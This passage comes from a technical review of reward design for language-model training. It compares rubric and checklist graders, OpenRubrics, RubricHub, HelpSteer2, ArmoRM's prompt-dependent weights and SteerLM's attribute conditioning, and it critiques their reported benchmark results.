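Rubrics helped the smallest grader most, by 4.7 points, but the next smallest gained only 0.1. A separate test that involved no training better supports the claim that rubrics let small graders catch up. It used 3,027 pairs, each with a physician-approved answer and a version that another model had deliberately made worse. Every grader picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the small graders improved most. The test may overstate the benefit if the rubrics came from the same approved answers that the graders had to recognize. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less.

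### Giving the weighing back to the grader

Implicit aggregation works, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep judgments and weights separate, because the grader sets each item's weight. A hospital that wanted safety to count double could edit the labels, but it would have to run tests to find out whether the scores had changed.

The reason may be that items overlap. In the bicarbonate rubric, four of the seven items depend on knowing that the first dose should be partial, and together they are worth 3.3 of the 5.3 points. A weighted sum counts that knowledge four times. A grader that reads the whole rubric can allow for the repetition, although nobody has checked whether this one did. Finer scores can't be the reason, because a rating from 1 to 10 has only ten possible values, while a weighted sum of seven items can have dozens.

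The hand-set weights may also have been poor. The model that wrote the rubrics had assigned 5 to essential items and −1 or −2 to pitfalls. The researchers replaced these with 1.0 and 0.9, so pitfalls counted almost as much as essential items. Because the new pitfall weight is positive, each pitfall item has to describe good behavior, as in "The response avoids misinformation". Yet the published item for the bicarbonate question begins "Does not mention the risks". A grader that applied those words literally would answer yes when the warning was missing, and the formula would add 0.9. If many items kept such wording, explicit aggregation rewarded some of the mistakes it was supposed to penalize. A grader that saw the label "pitfall" beside the item could infer that it described a mistake.

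The experiment compares a grader's judgment with only one formula, and a better formula might have outperformed the grader. Other systems nonetheless rely more on the grader's judgment. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a grader prompted to name its own criteria and weights, then give an overall score. The score doesn't have to follow those weights. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the grader compares several responses against a rubric with importance labels and picks a fixed number of winners. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the grader proposes a rubric before choosing between two responses. During training, it learns from a copy of itself that can see an expert's rubric.

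### Checklists made from bad answers

Many everyday requests have no reference answer. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a checklist for each instruction from flawed answers. Four small models respond to the instruction. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, uses their responses to list the ways a response could fail, then turns the list into yes-or-no questions, each with an importance from 0 to 100. If a user requests a sentence with the word "dense", the checklist contains two questions: whether the text contains the word (100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (75).

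The simpler, direct method generates a checklist from the instruction alone. The researchers compared direct and failure-based checklists by hand for 50 instructions and preferred the failure-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. Items in the failure-based checklists were more likely to ask about only one thing.

In early experiments, policies sometimes learned to describe an answer in general terms instead of giving it. The researchers therefore added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, to check whether the response addresses the request without digressing and whether its tone fits the context. This breaks their rule against combining two questions in one item, but it covers something that lists of specific requirements tend to miss.

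The large model also grades each item, scoring it 25 times from 0 to 100, and the average is the grader's score. For an item that code can check exactly, such as the number of commas, the model also writes a program, and the researchers average its result (0 or 100) with the grader's score. If the program finds too few commas and the grader gives 90, the item gets 45. Averaging can dilute an exact count with a guess, but it also reduces the effect of a program's mistakes. In one case, the code gave 100 to gibberish that was supposed to be a Spanish translation, and the grader gave it 0.

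The researchers then rank two responses to each prompt by the weighted average of their item scores. They keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and train on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, regardless of how far apart their scores were, so after the pairs are chosen, the weights matter only when they change which response is preferred.

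The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three tests below measure whether it follows specific constraints, and the last two compare its general answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The reward model ArmoRM scores several attributes separately, while Skywork gives a single score.

| Reward used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
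| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only reward that improved all five scores. The most informative comparison is with the second row, where the same grader also gave 25 scores per response and the only difference was that it had no checklist. Training on those scores made the policy worse on every test. The paper's title still overstates the result, because Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard.

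Viswanathan and colleagues also tested each reward's accuracy on RewardBench. The checklists scored 71.4 on safety, against 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM, and were also worse on reasoning. The researchers don't recommend checklists for safety training. Yet training with checklists produced a policy that followed constraints better, so accuracy on such a test is a poor guide to how well a reward works in training.

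The results were weaker for the base version of the model, which has not learned to follow instructions. Checklist training raised its FollowBench score to only 51.7, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 55.8. Grading the pairs was also slow, taking about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

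### Producing rubrics by the thousand

Rubric items can also come from human comparisons. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a language model a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and ask it for criteria that explain the preference. The model separates hard rules, which the prompt states explicitly, from principles such as sound reasoning. The same model then uses the rubric to choose between the two responses, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the choice matches the known preference.

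This filter is fairly weak. With two responses, a useless rubric passes half the time if the model guesses, and more often if the model can tell which response is better without any rubric. An irrelevant item can also stay in a rubric as long as the overall choice is right. For the science and medical prompts, the "known" preferences came from two existing reward models, so any bias in those models can carry over into the rubrics.

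Liu and colleagues used the data to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write a rubric and one to choose between responses after reading it. The pair averaged 70.1% on a set of reward-model tests, against 61.7% for the best comparable model of about that size. Without the training, the same underlying model scored 57.7% when it wrote and applied its own rubrics. In one test case, the user wanted fewer than two paragraphs. Two other graders preferred a more vivid response that broke the limit, but the trained pair caught the violation because its rubric included the limit as a hard rule.

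Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the method scored 79.5 on IFEval, compared with 78.6 for the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues. On InFoBench it scored 83.0, below the published 84.1 for checklists but above the 81.5 that Liu and colleagues measured when they ran the checklist-trained model themselves. The gain on HealthBench was small, from 21.6 to 23.8.

A rubric can be accurate and still useless for GRPO, since an item that every response meets has no effect on the advantages. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, try to prevent this by making rubrics harder. Their collection has about 110,000 rubrics, which they built in three stages:

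- Several models each write items from the question, a sample response and a set of guidelines.
- A model merges the lists, removing duplicates and conflicts.
- A model compares two of the best responses and adds items for whatever makes an excellent answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how efficiently the code handles an unusual input.

Rubrics for medical and writing prompts average more than 30 items, although the guidelines recommend at most 25. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scores only about 0.6 on these rubrics, which leaves room to reward improvement.

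To test the stages, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical prompts with the weighted-sum reward. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step gave a HealthBench score of 60.9. The score rose to 63.8 when they added the guidelines and sample response, to 65.0 when they also merged lists from several models, and to 66.2 when they added the harder items. In another comparison, they replaced the rubrics GPT-4o had written for the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues, which raised the score from 47.7 to 62.1. Much of that gain may come from using a newer model, since GPT-5.1's single-step rubrics already gave 60.9, though the two experiments used different questions.

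After a round of fine-tuning on the best-scoring sample responses, the 14-billion-parameter policy reached 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. The higher score doesn't mean the policy is better at medicine, because HealthBench rewards answers for meeting long lists of medical criteria, as the training did. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5 scored much higher than the policy, 85.7 to 58.5.

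The choice of grader also mattered. On 940 items, a 30-billion-parameter grader agreed with people almost as well as much larger ones. But training with a grader of that size produced a policy that scored 62.3, compared with 66.2 for the 120-billion-parameter grader the team adopted. Measuring agreement on a sample of items evidently misses some errors that matter in training. Li and colleagues also dropped items that subtract points, because training with them lowered the score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the grader's low accuracy on such items.

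Human revision of model-written rubrics still seems useful. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, a human-revised rubric was generally stricter than those from three leading models, but the researchers judged GPT-5.1's versions close enough to use at scale. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that human-written rubrics picked out the better response more accurately when they were specific to the question.

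A fixed rubric can also become less informative as the policy improves. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) has a model read reports of an agent's failed and successful runs and propose new items that would distinguish the two. Items that apply to nearly every run are candidates for replacement. This keeps the rubric informative, but removing a safety item that every run currently passes could leave a later relapse unnoticed.

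### Companies and released models

OpenAI reports that it has used rule-based rewards since GPT-4, but it describes fixed rules for safety. Much of the published work on prompt-specific rubrics also comes from companies, including Scale AI, Apple and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, but these studies are mostly experiments that train small open models.

Li and colleagues compare their policy with DR-Tulu-8B, Rubicon-preview, and Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, all of which they class as rubric-based. They also cite the technical reports of two much larger open models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in support of rubric-based evaluation. These citations alone don't establish that either model was trained with rubric scores, since rubrics can be used for evaluation without being used for training.

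### Policies that write their own rubric

In all these methods, the policy never sees the rubric. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, have the policy write one before it answers. The reward has three parts:

R = 0.3 · R_gold + 0.5 · R_self + 0.2 · R_format

R_gold is the answer's score on a rubric from OpenRubrics, and R_self is its score on the policy's own rubric. A trained grader checks all the items in one pass, and a formula gives each hard rule twice the weight of each principle. Yu and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, but it is explicit in the sense used here because a fixed formula combines separate verdicts.

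A policy that grades itself on its own rubric has an incentive to write an easy one. R_format is meant to prevent this. It is highest for a rubric with ten items and falls to zero at five or fifteen. Because it depends only on the number of items, ten trivial items would get the highest score, so the score on the outside rubric has to discourage trivial items.

With Qwen3-8B-Base, the method averaged 57.9 on three instruction-following tests. A policy that reasoned freely before answering and was trained only on the outside rubrics averaged 54.0. Weighting hard rules and principles equally lowered the average on two of the tests only slightly, from 45.2 to 44.6. As in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the choice of items seems to have mattered more than their stated importance.

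Without the outside rubric, training on R_self and the format reward still gave 57.2, slightly more than training with the outside rubric and no R_self. Yu and colleagues see this as a way for models to improve without outside supervision. But while the policy learned to follow its own rubrics more closely, those rubrics became worse for judging other answers. When another model used them to judge responses on RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 68.1%, down from 71.7% with rubrics from before the reinforcement learning. With training on the outside rubric, accuracy rose to 74.6%.

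## How do attribute-based models such as ArmoRM and SteerLM handle weights?

Attribute-based models rate every response on the same short list of qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Developers train them on responses that people or other models have rated, and the trained network outputs all its ratings in a single pass. A rubric, by contrast, can contain new questions for every prompt, but a grader has to read and answer each one.

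ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, uses weights that vary by prompt to combine its attribute ratings into a score. SteerLM, a training method from NVIDIA, does not weight the attributes. It puts the ratings in the prompt, and users request the ratings they want.

### The HelpSteer ratings

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, describe how about 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses from an NVIDIA language model. Each response got a rating from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

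- helpfulness, or how useful the response is overall
- correctness, which covers both errors and missing information
- coherence, or how clear and consistent the writing is
- complexity, from language a child could follow to that of an expert
- verbosity, or how much detail the response gives.

Helpfulness is a holistic score, and the researchers chose the other four attributes to explain it. A regression on those four attributes explains 73% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness has the strongest correlation with helpfulness (0.85), followed by coherence (0.63), while complexity and verbosity each correlate with it at around 0.25.

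The successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), has fewer responses and more careful ratings. It contains 21,362 responses, two for each prompt, and at least three people rated each one. At first, the annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence.

The team then clarified the instructions, dropped unreliable annotators, kept the three ratings that agreed best, and removed responses on which people still differed widely. Agreement rose to 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence, partly because removing ratings that disagree always raises agreement. The final dataset excludes about half of all the annotations.

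The extra care seems to have helped. A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. Both datasets use the same five attributes, so the choice of attributes can't explain the difference. But HelpSteer2 also uses different prompts, and its responses come from stronger models, so better agreement may not be the whole explanation.

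In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness ratings measure almost the same thing, with a correlation of 0.94. Verbosity is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness (0.06), which should make it easier for a reward model to distinguish quality from length.

### Five fixed weights

The HelpSteer2 reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs five numbers, one per attribute. A weighted sum merges them into one score. One version uses Llama 3 70B and another uses NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, with slightly different weights. The table shows both sets of weights, along with human ratings of two responses from the annotation guidelines. The prompt was a paragraph about a song, with a yes-or-no question about whether it contained any religious comments.

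| Attribute | Weight (70B) | Weight (340B) | Rating of "No" | Rating of "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0 | 2 |

(The paper prints the 340B model's weight for helpfulness as "0, 3", evidently a typo for 0.3.) With the 70B weights, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7. The sentence loses 0.65 for being less helpful and 0.80 for being wordier, but gains 0.55 for its more complex language.

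Fixed weights don't change with the user. If two explanations were otherwise equally good, the one in an expert's vocabulary would score 2.2 points higher than the one in a child's vocabulary, even if a child had asked the question.

Wang and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the values that worked best, not to express their priorities. They apparently ran the search on RewardBench, the same benchmark on which they reported accuracy. The reported accuracy is therefore probably too high, but only slightly, because five weights are too few to fit the quirks of 2,985 comparisons closely.

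For training policies, the researchers used the same ratings with a shorter formula:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The new formula was chosen because it best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench prompts. It drops complexity and verbosity. Changing the formula did not require new ratings or retraining the reward model.

PPO training on the goodness score had mixed results. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10, rose from 7.96 to 8.13. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test of picking true answers over false ones, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, although correctness had the largest weight in the goodness score. The researchers suspect that their training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions.

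### How ArmoRM sets its weights

ArmoRM replaces the fixed weights with ones that depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, start from an existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B. Its developers had trained it with the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for learning from comparisons:

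P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

R_A and R_B are the scores of the two responses, and training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible. If the annotators originally gave ratings, reducing them to choices discards the size of the difference, so a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. The scores are also hard to compare between prompts, since adding 10 to every score for one prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Such a shift would affect PPO but not GRPO.

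In the first stage, the researchers therefore train on the ratings themselves. They run each prompt and response through the existing model and save its hidden state at the last token, which is a list of a few thousand numbers that the network computes from the text. Then they fit a linear regression that predicts the ratings for 19 attributes from the hidden state. The rest of the network stays frozen, so a CPU can do the fitting.

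The 19 attributes come from eight datasets. Five come from HelpSteer. Another five, including truthfulness and honesty, come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gave the ratings. Five more concern code, one concerns safety, and the remaining three are overall scores from other collections. The researchers rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness attribute separate from UltraFeedback's because people rated one and GPT-4 rated the other, under different instructions. Most responses have ratings on only a few attributes, and the regression skips missing ratings.

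The next stage deals with length. Most of the attributes correlate strongly with verbosity, so a sum of them would favor long answers. The researchers subtract a share of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

ArmoRM sets each λᵢ so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses. If λ is 0.3 for helpfulness, a long response rated 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity drops to 0.53 (0.80 − 0.3 × 0.90), while a short one rated 0.70 and 0.20 drops to 0.64 and now ranks first.

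This removes the correlation only on average, and only for responses like those in UltraFeedback. The same λ applies when a prompt asks for a detailed report, so the correction penalizes length there too. A policy in training may also write responses unlike any in UltraFeedback, and the correlation could then return.

In the third stage, a small network called the gate sets the weights. It takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and always add up to 1. The score is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings:

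R = g₁(x)·r₁′ + g₂(x)·r₂′ + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉′

Here gᵢ(x) is the weight of attribute i for prompt x. These weights can't be negative, so the gate can't subtract verbosity, and the correction has to be made before the gate is applied. Wang and colleagues want safety to dominate when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer, and to matter little when someone needs help with math.

Finally, the researchers fit the gate to about a million pairs of responses from ten preference datasets. The loss for each pair is

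loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_chosen − R_rejected)))]

where β is a scale that training adjusts along with the gate. Only β and the gate change at this point, so the attribute ratings stay as they were. If annotators consistently preferred safe answers to dangerous questions, the loss would push the gate to give safety more weight on such prompts. Fitting weights to preferences is also possible when a prompted grader supplies the verdicts, as OpenAI's rule-based rewards showed.

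ArmoRM's gate takes only the prompt as input, so all responses to a prompt are scored with the same weights, and a policy can't change them by rewording its answer. Developers can inspect the weights for any prompt, but people neither wrote nor approved them. To check ArmoRM's overall priorities, developers would have to look at its weights on many different prompts.

### Nineteen readings of one hidden state

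ArmoRM looks like a panel of 19 judges whose votes a chairman then weighs. The algebra is simpler than that. Let h be the hidden state for a prompt and response. The regression multiplies h by a matrix W to get the ratings, the verbosity correction multiplies the ratings by another matrix A, and the gate takes a weighted sum:

R = g(x)ᵀ A W h = v(x)ᵀ h

For a given prompt, g(x) is fixed, and so is v(x), the product of the factors that multiply h. The score is therefore a single linear function of the hidden state h (plus a constant, if the regression includes one). An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model has the same form, except that its v is the same for every prompt.

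A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and there are two attributes:

correctness = 0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂

safety = 0.1h₁ + 0.8h₂

For a math question, the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and safety a weight of 0.1, so the score is 0.55h₁ + 0.26h₂. For a question about explosives, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the score is 0.20h₁ + 0.68h₂. Each score can be computed directly from h₁ and h₂, without separate scores for correctness and safety. HelpSteer2's weights are fixed, so one such formula would work for every prompt.

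ArmoRM computes all 19 attribute scores from the same hidden state instead of assessing each attribute independently. If a confident but false answer produces nearly the same hidden state as a true one, the scores for correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness will all be too high. Agreement among the 19 scores is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 19 separate checks would be. A prompted grader's errors can also be correlated, especially when one model answers every item, but the grader can reread the text to answer each specific question. It can also use a new item as soon as someone writes it, while ArmoRM would need a dataset of ratings for any new attribute.

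Wang and colleagues call ArmoRM interpretable because people can see how much each attribute contributed to a score. If 60% of a high score came from length, a developer could notice and reduce that weight. These contributions are exact, but they are only useful if the rating labeled "correctness" measures correctness. That is hard to establish because, in both HelpSteer datasets, people's ratings of correctness and helpfulness are so similar that a regression could predict both fairly well from a general impression of quality. The paper reports how often ArmoRM picks the better response, but not how accurate each of the 19 ratings is.

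In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) used software to trace how ArmoRM arrives at its score. One method adds up each network part's contribution to the score. Another swaps a part's output between the preferred and the rejected response and measures the change in score. If the first method revealed what drives the score, both would rank the parts similarly. For ArmoRM, the average rank correlation was −0.03, or practically none. The methods also failed to agree for Skywork, which has a single output, with a correlation of −0.26.

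These correlations come from only one pair of responses for each of three types of comparison. By default, the software also treats ArmoRM's score as the plain average of the 19 attributes, because the gate leaves no single direction to analyze. The result therefore probably describes an equally weighted ArmoRM, not the one people use. It is still a reason to doubt that breaking the score into parts explains what caused it.

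Another of Nadaf's measurements fits the idea that ArmoRM is more specialized. The ten parts of ArmoRM that contributed most overlapped by 43% to 67% between comparisons about helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, while the overlaps in Skywork were 82% to 100%. ArmoRM may thus use different parts of the network for different kinds of comparison, even though all 19 ratings are computed from the same final state. In Nadaf's bias tests, ArmoRM rewarded confident wording and had almost no preference for length, but each test used only two or three pairs, so either result could be chance.

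### What the RewardBench score shows

ArmoRM made its name on RewardBench in mid-2024. The comparison below is with the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network.

| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

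At 8 billion parameters, ArmoRM nearly matched the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, which had 89.3, and beat GPT-4 Turbo as a prompted grader, which had 84.2. (*HelpSteer2* gives 90.8 for ArmoRM and 92.0 for NVIDIA's model because it leaves out Prior Sets, a group of older test sets.)

ArmoRM scored 5.4 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model, but it also learned from hundreds of thousands of additional ratings and about a million preference pairs, including 80,000 about mathematical reasoning. The gain therefore doesn't show that attributes or prompt-dependent weights work better than a single score. The largest gains were in Chat Hard and Reasoning, and the extra data alone might account for much of the gain in Reasoning. A better test would train an ordinary single-output layer on the same data, or run ArmoRM with equal weights. The paper does neither, so it doesn't show how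 much the gate contributes.

By January 2025, the reward model that Li, Gao and colleagues trained with adaptive safety rules had scored higher than ArmoRM on the safety part of the benchmark. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good training results, as ArmoRM's mixed results in Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist experiments showed.

### SteerLM turns ratings into instructions

ArmoRM's ratings disappear into a score before they reach the policy. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, instead give the ratings to the policy directly. The method has four steps:

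1. Train an attribute predictor on responses with human ratings. The researchers used Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and seven of its attributes, including quality, toxicity, humor and creativity. The predictor reads a prompt and response and writes a line such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
2. Use the predictor to label other conversations that have no such ratings. It also relabels the original ones, which evens out differences between strict and lenient annotators.
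3. Fine-tune a language model to write each response, given both the prompt and the response's ratings. A bad response stays in the data with a low quality rating, so the model learns what bad responses look like without learning to give them by default.
4. Ask the new model for responses of the highest quality, have the predictor rate what it actually wrote, and fine-tune again on those responses with their actual ratings.

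All of this training is ordinary fine-tuning on text, with no reinforcement learning. After training, users put the attribute values they want before their question. The main tests used 9, the maximum, for quality and helpfulness, and 0 for every other attribute.

On 80 questions from the Vicuna benchmark, GPT-4 gave the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total points. But SteerLM's answers were about 60% longer, and GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. In blind comparisons of SteerLM, ChatGPT 3.5 and a third model, twelve volunteers also preferred SteerLM. The resulting ratings imply a 59% win rate against ChatGPT 3.5, but the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

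The labels accounted for most of the improvement. A model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without them reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's points, and adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%. Replacing the human ratings with the predictor's labels added another 4.6 points, and the fourth step added 0.5. NVIDIA's team left out the fourth step when it trained Llama 2 70B with the HelpSteer attributes.

The Llama model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.29 for the same fine-tuning without attributes and 7.21 for conventional reinforcement learning. In blind comparisons, people preferred it to the reinforcement-learning model 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues also retrained it without each of the five attributes in turn. Every omission lowered the MT-Bench score, and leaving out correctness lowered it most, to 6.92. Leaving out helpfulness raised the TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575, so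 asking for helpful answers may make the model slightly less truthful.

### Does the model deliver what the user asks for?

Some attribute settings have obvious effects. When asked for a good way to spend a day, SteerLM listed activities when humor was set to 0 and replied "By spending it with you, of course!" when it was set to 9. In the HelpSteer version, raising verbosity increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters.

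Other settings have little effect. Increasing the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 on hostile prompts raised an automatic toxicity score only from 0.063 to 0.104. Increasing the complexity setting raised the reading level from grade 8.5 to 9.1. The requested values guide the response only loosely, because nothing in the training checks whether the response matches them.

SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduce in *HelpSteer2*, adds such a check. It starts from Bayes' rule:

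P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

The left side is the probability that an ideal model would write response y, given prompt x and requested attribute values a. It is proportional to the probability that y has those values, which the reward model estimates, times the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write y. So an ideal model would write natural responses that meet the request.

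To approximate it, the researchers have the original SteerLM model write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. Each response gets an importance weight:

wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x) / Q′(yᵢ | a, x)

Q′ is the probability that the original SteerLM model would write the response, and dividing by it corrects for responses that this model writes too often. These weights apply to whole responses and do not determine how much each attribute counts.

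Suppose there are only two responses, and the ordinary model and the SteerLM model each have a 50% chance of writing either one. Response A has a 60% chance of having the requested values and response B has a 20% chance. Their importance weights are 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling to add up to 1. The model in training starts at 0.5 for each, so training makes A more likely until it is three times as likely as B.

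The published results don't show whether this made the model more obedient. The researchers trained with a single request, for the maximum of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and a middling 2 on complexity and verbosity. They then tested overall quality:

| Model based on Llama 3 70B | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
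| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Only the MT-Bench score improved, and the researchers also used MT-Bench to choose which version of a model to keep. The other three scores were no better than with ordinary fine-tuning, although some of the differences are within the margin of error.

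Outside NVIDIA, SteerLM has looked less stable. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) proposes ALT, which trains on feedback in words, and compares it with SteerLM on conversations. The paper reports that SteerLM moved far from the fine-tuned model it started from and reached a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. ALT and DPO stayed close to the starting model.

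That comparison used the paper's own version of SteerLM, which differs from NVIDIA's in the source of the ratings and the training procedure. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer tests, SteerLM's responses had a lower perplexity than the ordinary fine-tuned model's (2.9 compared with 8.2, measured with a different language model). The drift may therefore come from the reimplementation, or the method may work only with the right settings.

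Researchers still use SteerLM as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on about 361,000 conversations with a list of attributes and levels before each question. A second baseline gave the same information as a plain-language instruction.

### Target values are not weights

A SteerLM user sets the value a response should have on each attribute, not how much each attribute matters. For example, a user who sets quality to 9 and humor to 0 requests an excellent and entirely serious response, without making quality more important than humor.

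Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, illustrate a problem with SteerLM using a request to summarize *Romeo and Juliet*. A user who wants a short but excellent summary could ask for a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Such a summary may not exist, because a few words can't cover the plot. SteerLM would then have to miss at least one target, and the user hasn't said which miss would be worse.

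Their own method, Directional Preference Alignment, has the user set the trade-off. The user gives one number per attribute, and the squares of the numbers add up to 1. With helpfulness at 0.8 and verbosity at −0.6, the reward is 0.8 times the helpfulness rating minus 0.6 times the verbosity rating. Suppose the model could write three summaries, with invented ratings from 0 to 10:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
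|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Reward with weights 1 and 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | **9.0** |
| Reward with weights 0.8 and −0.6 | 3.4 | **4.0** | 1.8 |
| Reward with weights 0.6 and −0.8 | **2.2** | 1.6 | −1.8 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness gets the long summary, and one who strongly dislikes long answers gets the short one. Whatever the weights, at least one of the available summaries has the highest reward, so the user can't request a combination of attributes that none of them has.

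Wang and colleagues train the model by picking a random prompt and random weights, then writing the weights into the prompt. The model generates several responses, a reward model rates each on every attribute, and the response with the highest weighted sum of ratings goes into the training data. They fine-tune the model on these selected responses and repeat the process. One model thus learns to handle many weightings, and users can change theirs without retraining. In tests with Mistral-7B and only two attributes, helpfulness and length, the researchers report that users could control the balance between the two while the model stayed competitive with DPO. Like SteerLM, the model learns from examples, so it may still write something other than the best response for a user's weights.

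Target values also let users request a moderate amount of an attribute. A weighted sum can't express this preference, because more of an attribute is always better, always worse or irrelevant. A SteerLM user who wants a little humor, but not too much, can ask for 4 out of 9. NVIDIA researchers found that requesting a verbosity of 2 gave better responses than requesting the maximum of 4, whereas their reward model's verbosity weight of −0.40 always favors the lower rating.

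Some reasonable compromises also cannot win under any weights. If the medium summary scored 6.5 for helpfulness and 5.5 for verbosity, it would still be more helpful than the short one and shorter than the long one. But it would beat the short summary only if the weight on helpfulness were more than 3 times the penalty on verbosity, and it would beat the long one only if that weight were less than 1.4 times the penalty. A user who wanted the medium summary would have to specify its attribute values instead of weights.

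## Do graders answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones?

All the methods so far assume that a grader can answer small questions about a response correctly even if it might misjudge the whole. Mu and colleagues' largest grader got 93.6% of its propositions right, but many concerned easily recognized things such as apologies and threats. Medical items are harder. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that three recent language models agreed with the majority of physicians on 70% to 80% of the HealthBench verdicts they tested. Graders could still be less accurate when rating whole responses, so testing the assumption requires comparing their accuracy on both tasks.

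### Right about the items, wrong about the winner

A grader can agree with people on single items, agree with them about which of two responses is better, or agree with itself when it grades the same response again. It can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a grader that answers "yes" to everything always agrees with itself, but its answers can't distinguish good responses from bad ones.

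Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, and response A truly meets eight of them while response B meets seven. If the grader gets each verdict right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, A scores higher only about 60% of the time. The two responses tie in 24% of cases, and B scores higher in the other 16%. The grader makes two mistakes on average in its twenty verdicts, which is enough to hide a one-item difference. Gaps this small are probably common in training, because the responses in a group all come from the same policy.

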